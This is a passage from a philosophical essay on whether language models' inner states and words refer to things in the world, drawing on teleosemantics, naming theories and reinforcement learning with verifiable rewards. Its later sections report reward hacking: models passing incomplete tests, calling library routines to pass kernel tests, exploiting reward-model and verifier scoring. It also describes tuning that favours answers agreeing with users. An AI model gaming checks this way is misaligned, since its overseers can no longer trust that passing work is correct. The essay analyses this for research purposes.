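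Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, makes a similar argument against *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which claims that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. Harnad denies that they get round it. People who learn a word from its definition rely on other words that they have already connected to things, by learning through trial and error how to act correctly towards each kind of thing. A model trained only on text has no such words, so he thinks it can't learn from definitions in this way, and he calls what it does "cheating". His objection wouldn't apply to a robot that could deal with things as people do.

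Harnad is right that the uranium example doesn't settle the question. It shows that a person can refer to uranium without having encountered it, but not that she could do so without having encountered anything. She may refer to it partly by taking "uranium" to mean whatever scientists call by that name, which requires thoughts about scientists. A system that started with no content couldn't refer to uranium in that way.

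It is less clear what Anna's contact with other things contributes. She is connected to uranium through miners, physicists and textbooks, not through her experience of milk. Her experience of lifting things helps her understand the description of uranium as a heavy metal, which makes a great difference to whether she knows what she is talking about, but not obviously to which metal she is talking about.

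The argument about definitions also doesn't apply directly to teleosemantics, which appeals to a chain of causes and a history of selection. If a model's state were connected to Canberra only through a series of words, the model would be in the same position as the learner with the dictionary. But the causal chain passes through sentences and ends at the city, so it isn't circular, though critics can argue that it is the wrong kind of chain.

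Harnad says he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, and asks instead whether words mean anything *to* a model. He thinks a model's words mean something only to us. He may be right if meaning something to a system requires understanding, but a state in the frog's eye could be about flies without meaning anything to the frog in that sense. Harnad also accepts that a person can learn new words from a source that has no grounding, such as a dictionary or a chatbot. If so, our learning about the world from a chatbot is no evidence that its states have content.

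More sensory data wouldn't remove the dependence on other people. In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network that learned to predict millions of these recordings would connect "coconut" with the look and weight of coconuts, but only other people would have seen and held them. Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera to a model wouldn't help, and he thinks a learner needs a series of encounters of its own. But whether content requires such encounters is the point in dispute, so defenders of content in language models can fairly ask for an argument.

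### The coin detector and the survival robot

Philosophers were arguing about whether machines could have content of their own long before language models existed. John Searle distinguished intrinsic from derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. He held that people's mental states have the intrinsic kind, whereas maps, sentences and the states of computers are about things only because people use them in certain ways. In his view, a program could hold a perfect conversation without understanding any of it, and its symbols would be about something only for its users.

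Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, questioned this distinction using the example of a device in a vending machine. The device, the "two-bitser", enters a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. A worthless metal disc sometimes has the same effect, which we call a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Suppose someone sends the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, so vending machines respond to both coins in the same way. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks machine chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, its state now means that a quarter-balboa is in the slot, and an American quarter would cause a mistake. But if the device arrived in Panama by accident, its state doesn't mean this when the first quarter-balboa drops in.

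Searle and his allies could accept all of this. The two-bitser's content changes with its owner's purposes while its insides stay the same, so it seems to have only derived content, like Anna's magnet. Dennett therefore described a more complicated machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you plan to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 and build a robot to carry and protect the capsule. Since you can't foresee what will happen, you have to design the robot to learn, make plans and form alliances with other people's robots. It may even adopt a project that turns out badly for you.

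If artefacts can have only derived content, the robot's plans are about energy or danger only because of your purposes. But Dennett points out that our own bodies are, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, "survival machines" for our genes. By the same reasoning, the content of our thoughts would derive from our genes, which don't think about anything. Dennett concludes that nobody has the kind of content Searle reserves for minds. In his view, our thoughts are about things because natural selection designed us, and if it is unclear what some part of us is for, there may be no further fact to discover.

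Defenders of intrinsic content in language models can't simply adopt this argument, because it puts the model and its makers on the same level by denying that either has intrinsic content. Dennett also admits that the two cases differ, because the robot had an engineer with foresight and natural selection has none. Most teleosemanticists use this difference to argue that a frog can't have borrowed its content from natural selection, since natural selection has no content. A language model's raters do have content, so defenders of the model need a different answer.

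Dretske took a position between Searle's and Dennett's. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, he wrote that an artefact couldn't have original content when it was created but could acquire it later. At first it has only the functions its engineers assigned to it, but once it has learned from its surroundings, its states may have functions of their own. A trained language model fits this description, although its surroundings consist of text and verdicts. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between learning, when a state can't yet misrepresent, and what comes after, and he asked whether somebody blows a whistle to mark it. Language models have roughly such a line, because their developers stop adjusting the parameters before release.

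### Functions that come from other functions

Millikan also uses the term "derived", but for functions, not content. A derived proper function is one that something inherits from whatever produced it, like the function of the octopus's camouflage on an unfamiliar seabed. New beliefs have derived proper functions, and so do tools, because their makers' intentions have functions. So having derived proper functions would not make the content of a model's states second-hand, unless the content of everyone's new beliefs is second-hand too.

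A model's states may get functions both from the developers' intentions and from the effects for which training preserved them, and these functions can differ. For example, if raters unconsciously favour answers that agree with the user, tuning may strengthen a state that tracks the user's opinions, even though the developers wanted true answers and no rater thought about such a state. If the state has the function of tracking opinions, it got that function from what happened in training, since nobody intended it. This counts heavily against the charge that a model's content consists in the content of its selectors' thoughts.

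Wojciech Kryszak, another reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven, for example, at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller until it works, so in both cases a person judges success. Perhaps there is no deep difference. A teleosemanticist could say that the controller has a state about the oven's temperature, and would then face Burge's complaint that the theory finds representations almost everywhere. But the controller's state isn't about people's judgments just because people judge whether it works, since they are judging whether the oven is at the right temperature.

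### A dog that searches for explosives

Suppose a handler is training a dog to find explosives. She puts a sample in one of ten tins and throws the dog a ball when it sits beside the right one. After some weeks, it nearly always chooses correctly. The dog has no use for explosives, and neither did its ancestors. It sits beside them because its handler rewarded it for doing so, and she rewarded it because she wanted to find explosives.

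| | Frog | Detection dog | Text-bound model after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the state | A passing fly | Vapour from the sample | Text |
| What decides whether it succeeded | Whether the frog gets food | A handler who knows where the sample is | A judge who knows the answer or looks it up |
| Whose purposes set the standard | The frog's own needs | The handler's | The judge's and the developers' |

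The dog's state is about explosives, or perhaps about their smell, which is the frog problem again. Either way, it is about something outside the handler's head. If a suitcase contains explosives and she is sure it doesn't, the dog that sits down beside it is right and she is wrong. If she retires and never thinks about explosives again, the dog's state keeps its content. The dog couldn't have acquired this content without her, and it would have acquired different content if she had trained it on truffles. But she can't change what the state is about by changing her mind, the way Anna can with the magnet.

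So a system can have intrinsic content even if someone else's purposes set the standard of success. Cojocariu could reply that the dog was already connected to the world through its nose and its love of balls. That is true and explains why the training works, but nothing in the dog's life connected it to explosives in particular until the handler began to reward it.

The dog might also learn to watch the handler, who may lean slightly towards the tin she thinks is right. It would then get its ball even when someone had moved the sample without telling her. As with the model that judged a hundred claims, following the selector's beliefs can bring more rewards than following the facts. The handler can prevent this by asking a colleague to hide the sample and not tell her where it is until the dog has sat down.

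Developers can keep a judge's opinion out of a prompt in much the same way, but they can't keep people's beliefs out of the text. A text-bound model differs from the dog in this respect. The handler's beliefs about a suitcase don't affect the vapour that reaches the dog's nose, even if she wipes a cloth over the suitcase and takes the cloth to the dog. But a journalist who believes that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney will write that it does.

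A closer comparison is a pupil who reads the name of Tuvalu's capital in an atlas, writes it down and gets a tick from her teacher. The atlas and the tick both depend on what other people believe, and the pupil still ends up with a belief about Tuvalu. But she hasn't learned everything this way, since she has also been out in the rain and burnt her fingers on a stove. Her case is therefore better support for the view that any one of a model's states could have content than for the view that all of them could. A critic who thinks total dependence on other people's beliefs rules out content should be able to say what the rain and the stove contribute to her belief about Tuvalu. Harnad can say they help her understand the atlas, but that doesn't explain why her belief is about Tuvalu and not some other island.

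## Can a model's words refer even if its inner states do not?

Suppose Anna copies out a shopping list for her neighbour. The list is in Hungarian, which she can't read, but she copies the letters carefully. One line is "tej", the Hungarian word for milk. The word on Anna's copy also refers to milk. A Hungarian shopkeeper who read it would be right to hand over milk and wrong to hand over bread. Yet when Anna wrote "tej", nothing in her head connected the word to milk.

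So a word can refer to something even if whoever wrote it down had no thought about that thing. The word "Canberra" in a language model's output might likewise refer to the city, even if every argument about training failed and no state inside the model were about Canberra.

### Theories of words and theories of minds

Neander's and Papineau's accounts of the frog's detector are theories of mental content. A theory of linguistic content explains how words come to be about things and what a speaker says by using them on a particular occasion. Grindrod thinks preference tuning is too marginal to give models states about the world, and argues that we should judge models by a theory of linguistic content. Grindrod's reason is that we wonder about language models because of the sentences they produce, so we should ask what it takes to produce a meaningful sentence.

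Dependence on other people is less of a problem for words than for inner states. A frog's detector doesn't need any earlier representations, but nearly every word we use had a meaning before we learned it. So the fact that a model got its words from us is no reason to deny that they refer, whatever we think about inner states that depend on testimony.

However, the two kinds of theory may not be independent. Paul Grice is associated with the view that a sentence's meaning is determined by what speakers intend to convey by it. If that is right, words can't refer unless minds already do. Grindrod, following Emma Borg, answers that people may have needed such intentions to set up a convention without needing them every time they follow it.

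### Why we copy words

On Millikan's theory, words have their own selection history. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, she describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce partly because of precedent, not because those patterns work better than the alternatives. English speakers say "milk" and Hungarians say "tej", and either word would do. She denies that people need to reason their way to such a convention.

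Speakers and hearers keep using a word because it benefits them both, not just because of precedent. When Anna's flatmate tells her there is milk in the fridge, Anna can have milk in her tea, and her flatmate benefits because Anna stops asking. If people who heard "milk" kept finding orange juice, they would stop acting on the word, and speakers would have little reason to keep saying it. Millikan calls the effect that keeps both sides using a word its stabilizing function.

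Grammatical forms have stabilizing functions too. The function of a declarative sentence is to give the hearer a true belief, and that of an imperative is to get the hearer to comply. A particular sentence keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, as with a lie or a note that nobody finds. A declarative sentence, like a honeybee's dance, works by corresponding to a state of affairs according to a rule, and that rule gives the sentence its truth conditions.

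If this is right, the worry about selection on text doesn't apply to words in the way it applies to a model's states, because selection acted on the word "milk" for centuries among people who drank and bought milk. If a model's "milk" is a copy in the relevant sense, it inherits a history that involves milk, whatever training did to the model.

### What counts as copying a word?

A word is copied only if it has its form because earlier uses had that form. An ant that happens to trace "milk" in the sand hasn't copied the word, because it would have walked the same route even if English had a different word for milk. Language models easily meet this condition, since they would output "melk" if everybody had spelled the word that way.

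But a parrot meets this condition too. Grindrod therefore adds that the word's stabilizing function must help explain why it was reproduced on this occasion. A parrot squawks "milk" at the postman because it has often heard the sound. The word's usefulness explains why people said it in front of the parrot, but not why the parrot says it now. A model outputs "milk" after "She opened the fridge and poured herself a glass of" because people use the word in sentences like that, and they use it there because it tells their listeners something. Grindrod thinks pre-training makes a model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word, and that those factors then affect what it outputs.

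He thinks this distinguishes large models from a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. The distinction seems less sharp than he suggests, because a word's function also helps explain a bigram model's output. The model outputs "milk" after "semi-skimmed" because people often ask for semi-skimmed milk, and they ask in those words because doing so gets them milk.

A bigram model and a large language model may be better distinguished by what they copy. The bigram model copies words and short phrases but not the forms of whole sentences. Its "milk" may refer to milk even though the string around it expresses no proposition. The large model also copies sentence forms, which on Millikan's theory have functions of their own, so its output can be a sentence that is true or false.

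Grindrod admits that the function plays a different part in the two cases. Anna says "milk" because she wants her flatmate to buy some, whereas a model outputs the word because of an enormous analysis of past usage. He concludes that models use words meaningfully but in "a quite particular, non-human way".

### Names and the people who maintain them

Grindrod's other argument concerns names. Saul Kripke held that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to when someone first gave it to its bearer. Each person in the chain must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Without this requirement, someone who named a pet aardvark "Napoleon" would still be referring to the emperor when they used the name for their pet.

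Gareth Evans objected with the case of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to follow existing usage, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, which it still refers to today. Evans later proposed that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise the thing and add information from their own dealings with it, while consumers only draw on the information. The people who knew Aristotle were producers of his name, and everyone alive today is a consumer.

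Some of the information may be false. We could all be wrong about where Aristotle was born and the name would still refer to him, because it refers to the person its producers dealt with, not to whoever best fits the description.

Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They can answer questions about a named thing and rephrase or expand their answers, which is hard to explain unless they have stored the information that goes with the name. He also cites tests in which a model has to classify what names stand for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, it should label "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a place and "NHS" as an organisation. Even models that had only been pre-trained, such as GPT-2, gave promising results on such tests.

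Grindrod denies that models can be producers in a naming practice. If a new bridge opens in Canberra, someone who has dealings with the city has to add this to what people associate with its name. A model might change a naming practice by spreading a claim widely enough, as an influential historian could by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle, but neither would be a producer, because neither has had dealings with Aristotle himself. Grindrod also leaves open what determines the reference of a word like "that", which often depends on pointing or on what speaker and hearer can both see.

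Evans's theory is less useful than Millikan's to someone who thinks models have no states about the world. Evans required a consumer of the name "Canberra" to store information about Canberra, and a critic can ask why the information a model stores is about the city and not just the word. On Millikan's theory, a word's meaning depends on the history of its copies, and the copier needn't have stored anything about what the word refers to. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, a requirement Grindrod drops when he applies the theory to models.

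### Is a word's history enough?

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also appeal to the history of words, but without Millikan's functions. They start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he repeats the sentence to someone else. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's statement is false, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke's only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the name's history connects Luke's use of it to Peano, and that a model receives words with the same histories. So it is misleading to say that models learn only from meaningless strings.

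Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from the internalist side, on which a word's meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises an objection that externalists must answer too. Our use of "water" goes back to encounters with H₂O, but also to encounters with oxygen, because every drop of water contains oxygen. If "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, something other than this causal history must explain why.

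Ostertag considers whether we could defer to chemists, who presumably don't call a flask of pure oxygen "water". But chemists' use of the word varies. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a heating bath will accept something less pure than one running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if it turns out that models have the right intentions or that reference doesn't require deference to other speakers. He denies only that a causal history is enough if neither condition holds.

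Millikan has a reply to the problem about oxygen. If someone tells a thirsty traveller that there is water behind the hill and she finds only oxygen there, she is still thirsty. People kept using the word "water" because it sometimes led hearers to water, not because the water contained oxygen. As with the vervets' alarm calls, what a signal's users needed from the world narrows down what the signal means. This rules out oxygen, though it may not rule out every alternative, since another drinkable liquid would also have satisfied the traveller. So someone who thinks models' words refer because of their history has a reason to appeal to the words' selection history, not just to a chain of causes.

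### Photocopiers and new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and call it bibliotechnism. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty machine and nobody meant to copy it. Lederman and Mahowald say the copy has derivative meaning because it inherits its meaning from an original. The author's own page has basic meaning, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce.

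But models also produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, so it must mean something. The name comes from one source and the rest of the sentence from another.

A new sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, like Lederman and Mahowald's example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They propose that a model's new sentences have derivative meaning if the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, so that it produces intelligible text after training on intelligible text and gibberish after training on gibberish. Current models seem to pass this rough test.

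This is close to the conclusion we reached from Millikan's theory, but Grindrod argues for more than derivative meaning. He thinks a model can use words in the same sense as an ordinary speaker, without the beliefs and intentions that Lederman and Mahowald require for basic meaning. On Millikan's theory, the distinction between basic and derivative meaning matters less, because nearly all of an ordinary speaker's words are copies too.

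### Who was Marion Starlight?

Lederman and Mahowald's main objection to bibliotechnism concerns names with no earlier uses. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the overthrow of the Committee's leaders in 1794. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. Probably no one had called him this before, so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy.

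They consider whether some person's intentions could connect the name to Robespierre.

| Whose intentions? | Lederman and Mahowald's difficulty |
|---|---|
| The raters in preference tuning | An untuned model could probably play the game well enough too |
| The developers | They might have built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process might have produced the same prompt by chance |
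| The reader | A reader can make equally good sense of marks that the wind leaves in sand |

Lederman and Mahowald find the reader's intentions the most promising of these, but they prefer the simpler explanation that the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. A teleosemanticist would need more than this, since the untrained model in Swamp LLM would play the game equally well.

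The name may not refer to Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just also belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day, so most of the description fits him about as well. If a person had made up the name, we would settle this by asking whom she had in mind.

We could try something similar with the model by asking where Marion Starlight was born and rerunning the conversation from that point a hundred times. If the model sometimes answers "Arras", where Robespierre was born, and sometimes "Decize", where Saint-Just was born, it probably hadn't selected either man, and the name may have no definite referent. If it always answers "Arras", it may have a state that selected Robespierre before it wrote the description, or it might be inferring the answer from its own description each time, as a reader would. To find out which, researchers could look for a state that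 seems to stand for Robespierre, change it to the corresponding state for Saint-Just while leaving the description alone, and see whether the answer changes to "Decize".

Millikan could say that "Marion Starlight", though a new name, comes from an existing practice of inventing pseudonyms and so inherits the function of standing for whomever the model had chosen. But this explains the name's reference only if something in the model determined a choice. If no state in the model can be about Robespierre, it is hard to see what could have determined it.

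A detailed enough description could fix the name's reference instead. Newspapers could use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed the Whitechapel murders without knowing who it was. If ChatGPT had added that Starlight was born in Arras, the description would have fitted Robespierre and not Saint-Just. But where the description doesn't settle who is meant, the reference of an invented name seems to depend on the content of an inner state. "Canberra" is different because other people settled its reference long ago.

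### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that "Canberra" refers to nothing when a model outputs it. They hold that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the first claim with Sita, who sees something stuck in a window. She takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that Sita is wrong, even though her words would be true if "bat" meant the piece of sports equipment. So her intention seems to determine what she said.

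They extend this to words that don't seem ambiguous. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The intention can be implicit, so the speaker needn't think about conventions. It is enough if Sita's concept of the flying animal explains why she says "bat".

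Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model lacks even implicit intentions. It breaks text into tokens that often aren't words, and it uses the same vector for "bat" whichever meaning the word has. It is trained only to predict which token is likely to come next, and a similar network could do the same arithmetic on images or proteins. On their view, we find its sentences meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". We can still learn from such sentences, because we usually choose the interpretation that makes them relevant and informative.

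Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about vectors is true only before the model adjusts them to the context. After that, "bat" can produce different activity in an answer about flying mammals than in a report of a baseball game. If this difference explains which words the model outputs, it plays part of the role that they give to implicit intentions. Whether the activity counts as an implicit intention depends on whether it is about bats. They say it isn't, because training is only about tokens, but a teleosemanticist may disagree for the reasons already considered about pre-training and tuning. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't use the lack of intentions as independent evidence that models have no content.

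It also matters less than some suggest that tokens aren't words. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a program that worked letter by letter could still produce meaningful words if it reliably preserved the patterns that make letters into words. Anna likewise produced a meaningful word when she copied "tej" one letter at a time.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the training text looked the same in both languages, the model would have the same weights and produce the same sentences. They conclude that the model is sensitive to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. This may well be a problem for Lederman and Mahowald's test, but it doesn't show that the sentences mean nothing. A photocopier would also make identical copies of a page in English and a page in English\*, and each copy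 would mean what its original meant.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have meaning, since the machine preserves a text whose author had intentions. They disagree with Grindrod and with Mandelkern and Linzen about systems that arrange words in new ways. If Anna's neighbour had written an ambiguous word, Anna's copy would have meant whatever he meant by it. But when a model produces a new sentence about a bat in the window, no single author's intention could settle which kind of bat "bat" refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a speaker may need only a very slight intention, such as a general one to belong to a linguistic community. But an intention that general wouldn't determine which kind of bat the word refers to.

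A follower of Millikan can answer that "bat" is really two words that look alike, each with its own history, and that a new use belongs to whichever history explains it. If a model outputs "bat" in reply to a question about flying mammals, it does so because of past sentences about the animal, so the word refers to the animal. Grindrod also mentions a possibility he takes from Eliot Michaelson, that what a word refers to can depend on what happens later, such as how the conversation continues.

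Neither answer covers every case. If a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, past uses of "bat" for the animal and for the club may both have contributed, and there may be no fact about which one the sentence concerns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call the output meaningless. That seems too strong, since the sentence could still only be about an animal or a club. Their argument gives good reason to think that some of a model's sentences lack a definite meaning, but not that all do.

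### From the word back to the state

Even if a model's "Canberra" refers to the city, it doesn't follow that the state that produced the word is about the city too. The state may stand for the word, and the word for the city, but aboutness doesn't pass along such a chain. A library's shelf mark can stand for a biography of Napoleon without being about Napoleon. Anna's "tej" refers to milk, but her thought as she copied it was about the shapes of three letters.

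The reference of public words can still affect the content of a model's states indirectly. When a judge rewards "Canberra" because it is the right answer, the answer is right only because people use that name for that city. If they had always called that city "Sydney" and the larger city "Canberra", the same answer would have been wrong, and an accurate judge would have rejected it. So what words refer to helps determine which answers are true, and what a state must track if tuning rewards truth. But if the state comes to be about the city, that is because of selection for true answers, not because the word it produces already refers to the city.

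A model that has had only pre-training might output "The capital of Australia is Sydney." On Millikan's theory of words, that sentence can be about Australia, and it is false. It would be false even if the states that produced it represented only which words tend to follow which, and represented that accurately.

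## Does it matter whether a reader or the world decides what counts as success?

"The capital of Australia is Sydney" succeeds in pre-training if the document continues that way, and in preference tuning if the judge believes it. Opinions matter less when a model writes a program, because a program that should sort a list but crashes has failed even if people thought it looked right. Developers now train many language models on tasks like this, where a machine checks the answer, and some train robots on whether they pick something up.

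| What delivers the verdict | How it reaches one | How a wrong answer can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A human reader | Compares two answers and picks one | The reader believes it, or likes how it sounds |
| A reward model | Predicts which answer readers would pick | The prediction is bad, or the readers share a mistake |
| A test or proof checker | Runs the program or checks each step of the proof | The tests leave something out, or their author made a mistake |
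| A physical outcome | The cup ends up on the shelf or it doesn't | Whoever or whatever records the outcome gets it wrong |

### A model in place of the judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers judges would prefer. The reward model can score answers that nobody has ranked, so many of the answers that shape the language model are never read by a person.

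Suppose the judges compared answers about Australia and Poland but none about Tuvalu. The reward model will still score an answer that names Tuvalu's capital. Reward models usually start out as pre-trained language models, so this one may have a state that tracks the capital, and its score may favour the truth on a point no judge checked. Or it may have learned only that judges like confident answers, in which case it will favour any confident answer about Tuvalu. Tuning selects for truth at this stage only if truth affected the judges' choices and also affects the reward model's predictions of those choices.

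The language model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, since an answer that the reward model overrates gets the same reward as one that deserves its score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls avoiding this problem the key advantage of replacing the reward model with an automatic check.

### One programming task

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as training in which the reward comes from an external checker that follows fixed rules. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a patient's weight in kilograms and returns a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram, but never more than 1,000 milligrams. Training might go like this:

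1. The model writes several attempts. In *Rate or Fate* (2026), an experiment with 10,239 training tasks in the programming language Python, it wrote eight for each.
2. A checking program saves each attempt next to a set of tests and runs them. One test might give the function a weight of 20 and require the answer 300, and another might give it 80 and require 1,000.
3. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all the tests, and 0 if it fails any of them or takes too long. The sample checker in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows three seconds.
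4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable.

A common formula for the fourth step is:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward)/standard deviation of the rewards

Here *r* is an attempt's reward, and *A* is its advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces the attempt. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failed one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so training has no difference to reinforce. Many versions also penalise the model for moving far from its original probabilities, though *Rate or Fate* set this penalty to zero to isolate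 the effect of the rewards.

Nobody has to read any of the eight attempts. The model's output is still text, but it makes a computer do something.

### The program, the tests or the patient

Suppose training strengthens a state that helps the model write the part of the function that limits the dose. The state might be about what the function will do, what the tests require, or how much medicine is safe.

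Safety is the least likely of these. If doctors discovered that anything over 500 milligrams was dangerous, the rewards would stay the same until somebody rewrote the task. If the task's author had typed 150 instead of 15, and used the same figure in the tests, training would have reinforced functions that poison people. Tracing the chain back through the author to the facts about the medicine, as we did through the judge to Canberra, is less promising here. The judge's question requires the model to supply the capital, but this task's description already includes the figures, so a model can write the function correctly without any state about patients.

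Choosing between the program and the tests is harder. Suppose the author tests only weights up to 60 kilograms. The largest dose is then 900 milligrams, and a function with no upper limit on the dose passes every test. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a real case in which some models asked to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, passed the tests by calling ready-made routines from a standard library instead. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* therefore goes too far in claiming that a verifiable reward "directly measures task correctness". *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) similarly calls such rewards reliable and says that the model can't directly manipulate them. That may be true of the checker, but a model can still exploit a gap in the tests.

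*Rate or Fate* uses separate symbols for whether a program is correct and whether the checker passes it, and it deliberately adds errors to the checker. If a checker passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, a correct program is still four and a half times as likely to earn the reward, so states that help produce correct programs will tend to survive. A gap in the tests does more damage than random errors, because the same kind of wrong program passes every time. If the function with no limit always passes, the rewards can't explain why the model keeps a state for the limit.

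However, the model usually can't see all the tests, and the tests for the next task will have different gaps. A state that tracks what a program does with its inputs will help with nearly every task, while a state that tracks a particular gap will help only if many test authors leave that gap. The surviving states are therefore most likely to be about what a program will do when it runs, except where test authors tend to overlook the same things.

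This is a modest kind of content about the world, but it goes further than Othello-GPT's. Unlike a list of Othello moves, which can't be wrong about the game, the text around a program can be wrong about the program. The model might add the comment "never returns more than 1,000" to a function that returns 1,200 for a patient of 80 kilograms. If a state in the model matches the comment and not the function, the attempt fails the test and training weakens the state, even if nobody has any belief about the function.

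### Proofs and databases

A proof can cover every input, not just the few that a test covers. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer states what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program does it for every permitted input. Verification would expose the function that has no dose limit, if the programmer stated the requirement properly. If she required only that the dose never exceed 1,000 milligrams, a function that always returned 0 would pass.

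*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that quickly learned to earn rewards from Dafny's verifier. By the end of the first run, its average reward was 0.752 on training tasks but had fallen to 0.539 on separate validation tasks. According to the paper, higher rewards don't by themselves establish that a model has become better at verification, so the study examines whether the model was exploiting the way the verifier awarded points in stages. If it was, some of the states that training preserved may have been useful only for earning points under that scheme.

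Automatic checks are most reliable for subjects such as mathematics and games, where rules determine the right answer. It is also hardest in these subjects to say what part of the world a state would be about. The number 7 doesn't cause anything, so a state can't carry information about it the way smoke carries information about fire.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists factual questions among those a machine can check, by looking up the answer in a database. But a person had to enter that answer, presumably because they believed it. If someone had entered "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney" every time, whereas a group of human judges would probably include a few who knew better. So an automatic check doesn't always remove people's beliefs from the process, and here it gives one person's belief more influence.

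### Adding eyes and arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, that is, for a model to be about anything outside text. They argue that text-bound models can already have such grounding, and they describe systems that lack it despite having images or a robot body, because they don't have the right history of training.

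One of these is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Suppose a training batch contains three photographs, each with its own caption. Of the nine possible pairs, three are right. Training makes the vectors in those three pairs more alike and the vectors in the other six less alike. CLIP therefore connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, which is a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding. But the training rewards CLIP for finding which caption came with which picture, and in their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière saw no obvious way for it to give CLIP's states functions that concern dogs.

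Their verdict seems a little harsh, given their view of text. A state that tracked dogs would help CLIP match thousands of photographs and captions, for much the same reason that a state for the flooded river helps a model predict different wordings. If that argument works for ordinary text, it should work for CLIP. If it works only for games, it supports neither CLIP nor a pre-trained language model. In either case the images make no difference in principle, because they too record what other people have seen.

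Images may not even add much knowledge. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues asked 30 models more than 1,700 questions about what people learn through the senses. Models that took in images did no better than text-only ones. This result concerns what models know, not what their states refer to, but it counts against the assumption that image input must bring a model closer to the world.

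Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a language model with a body is SayCan, in which the model directs a robot. Given the instruction "bring me an apple", the language model writes a list of steps, such as finding an apple and picking it up, and a separate control system moves the robot. If the gripper misses the apple, the language model doesn't change, because nobody trains it on the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that the steps are goals, not statements, so "pick up the apple" isn't false just because the apple is still on the table. They leave open whether meeting or missing a goal might be a different standard of success.

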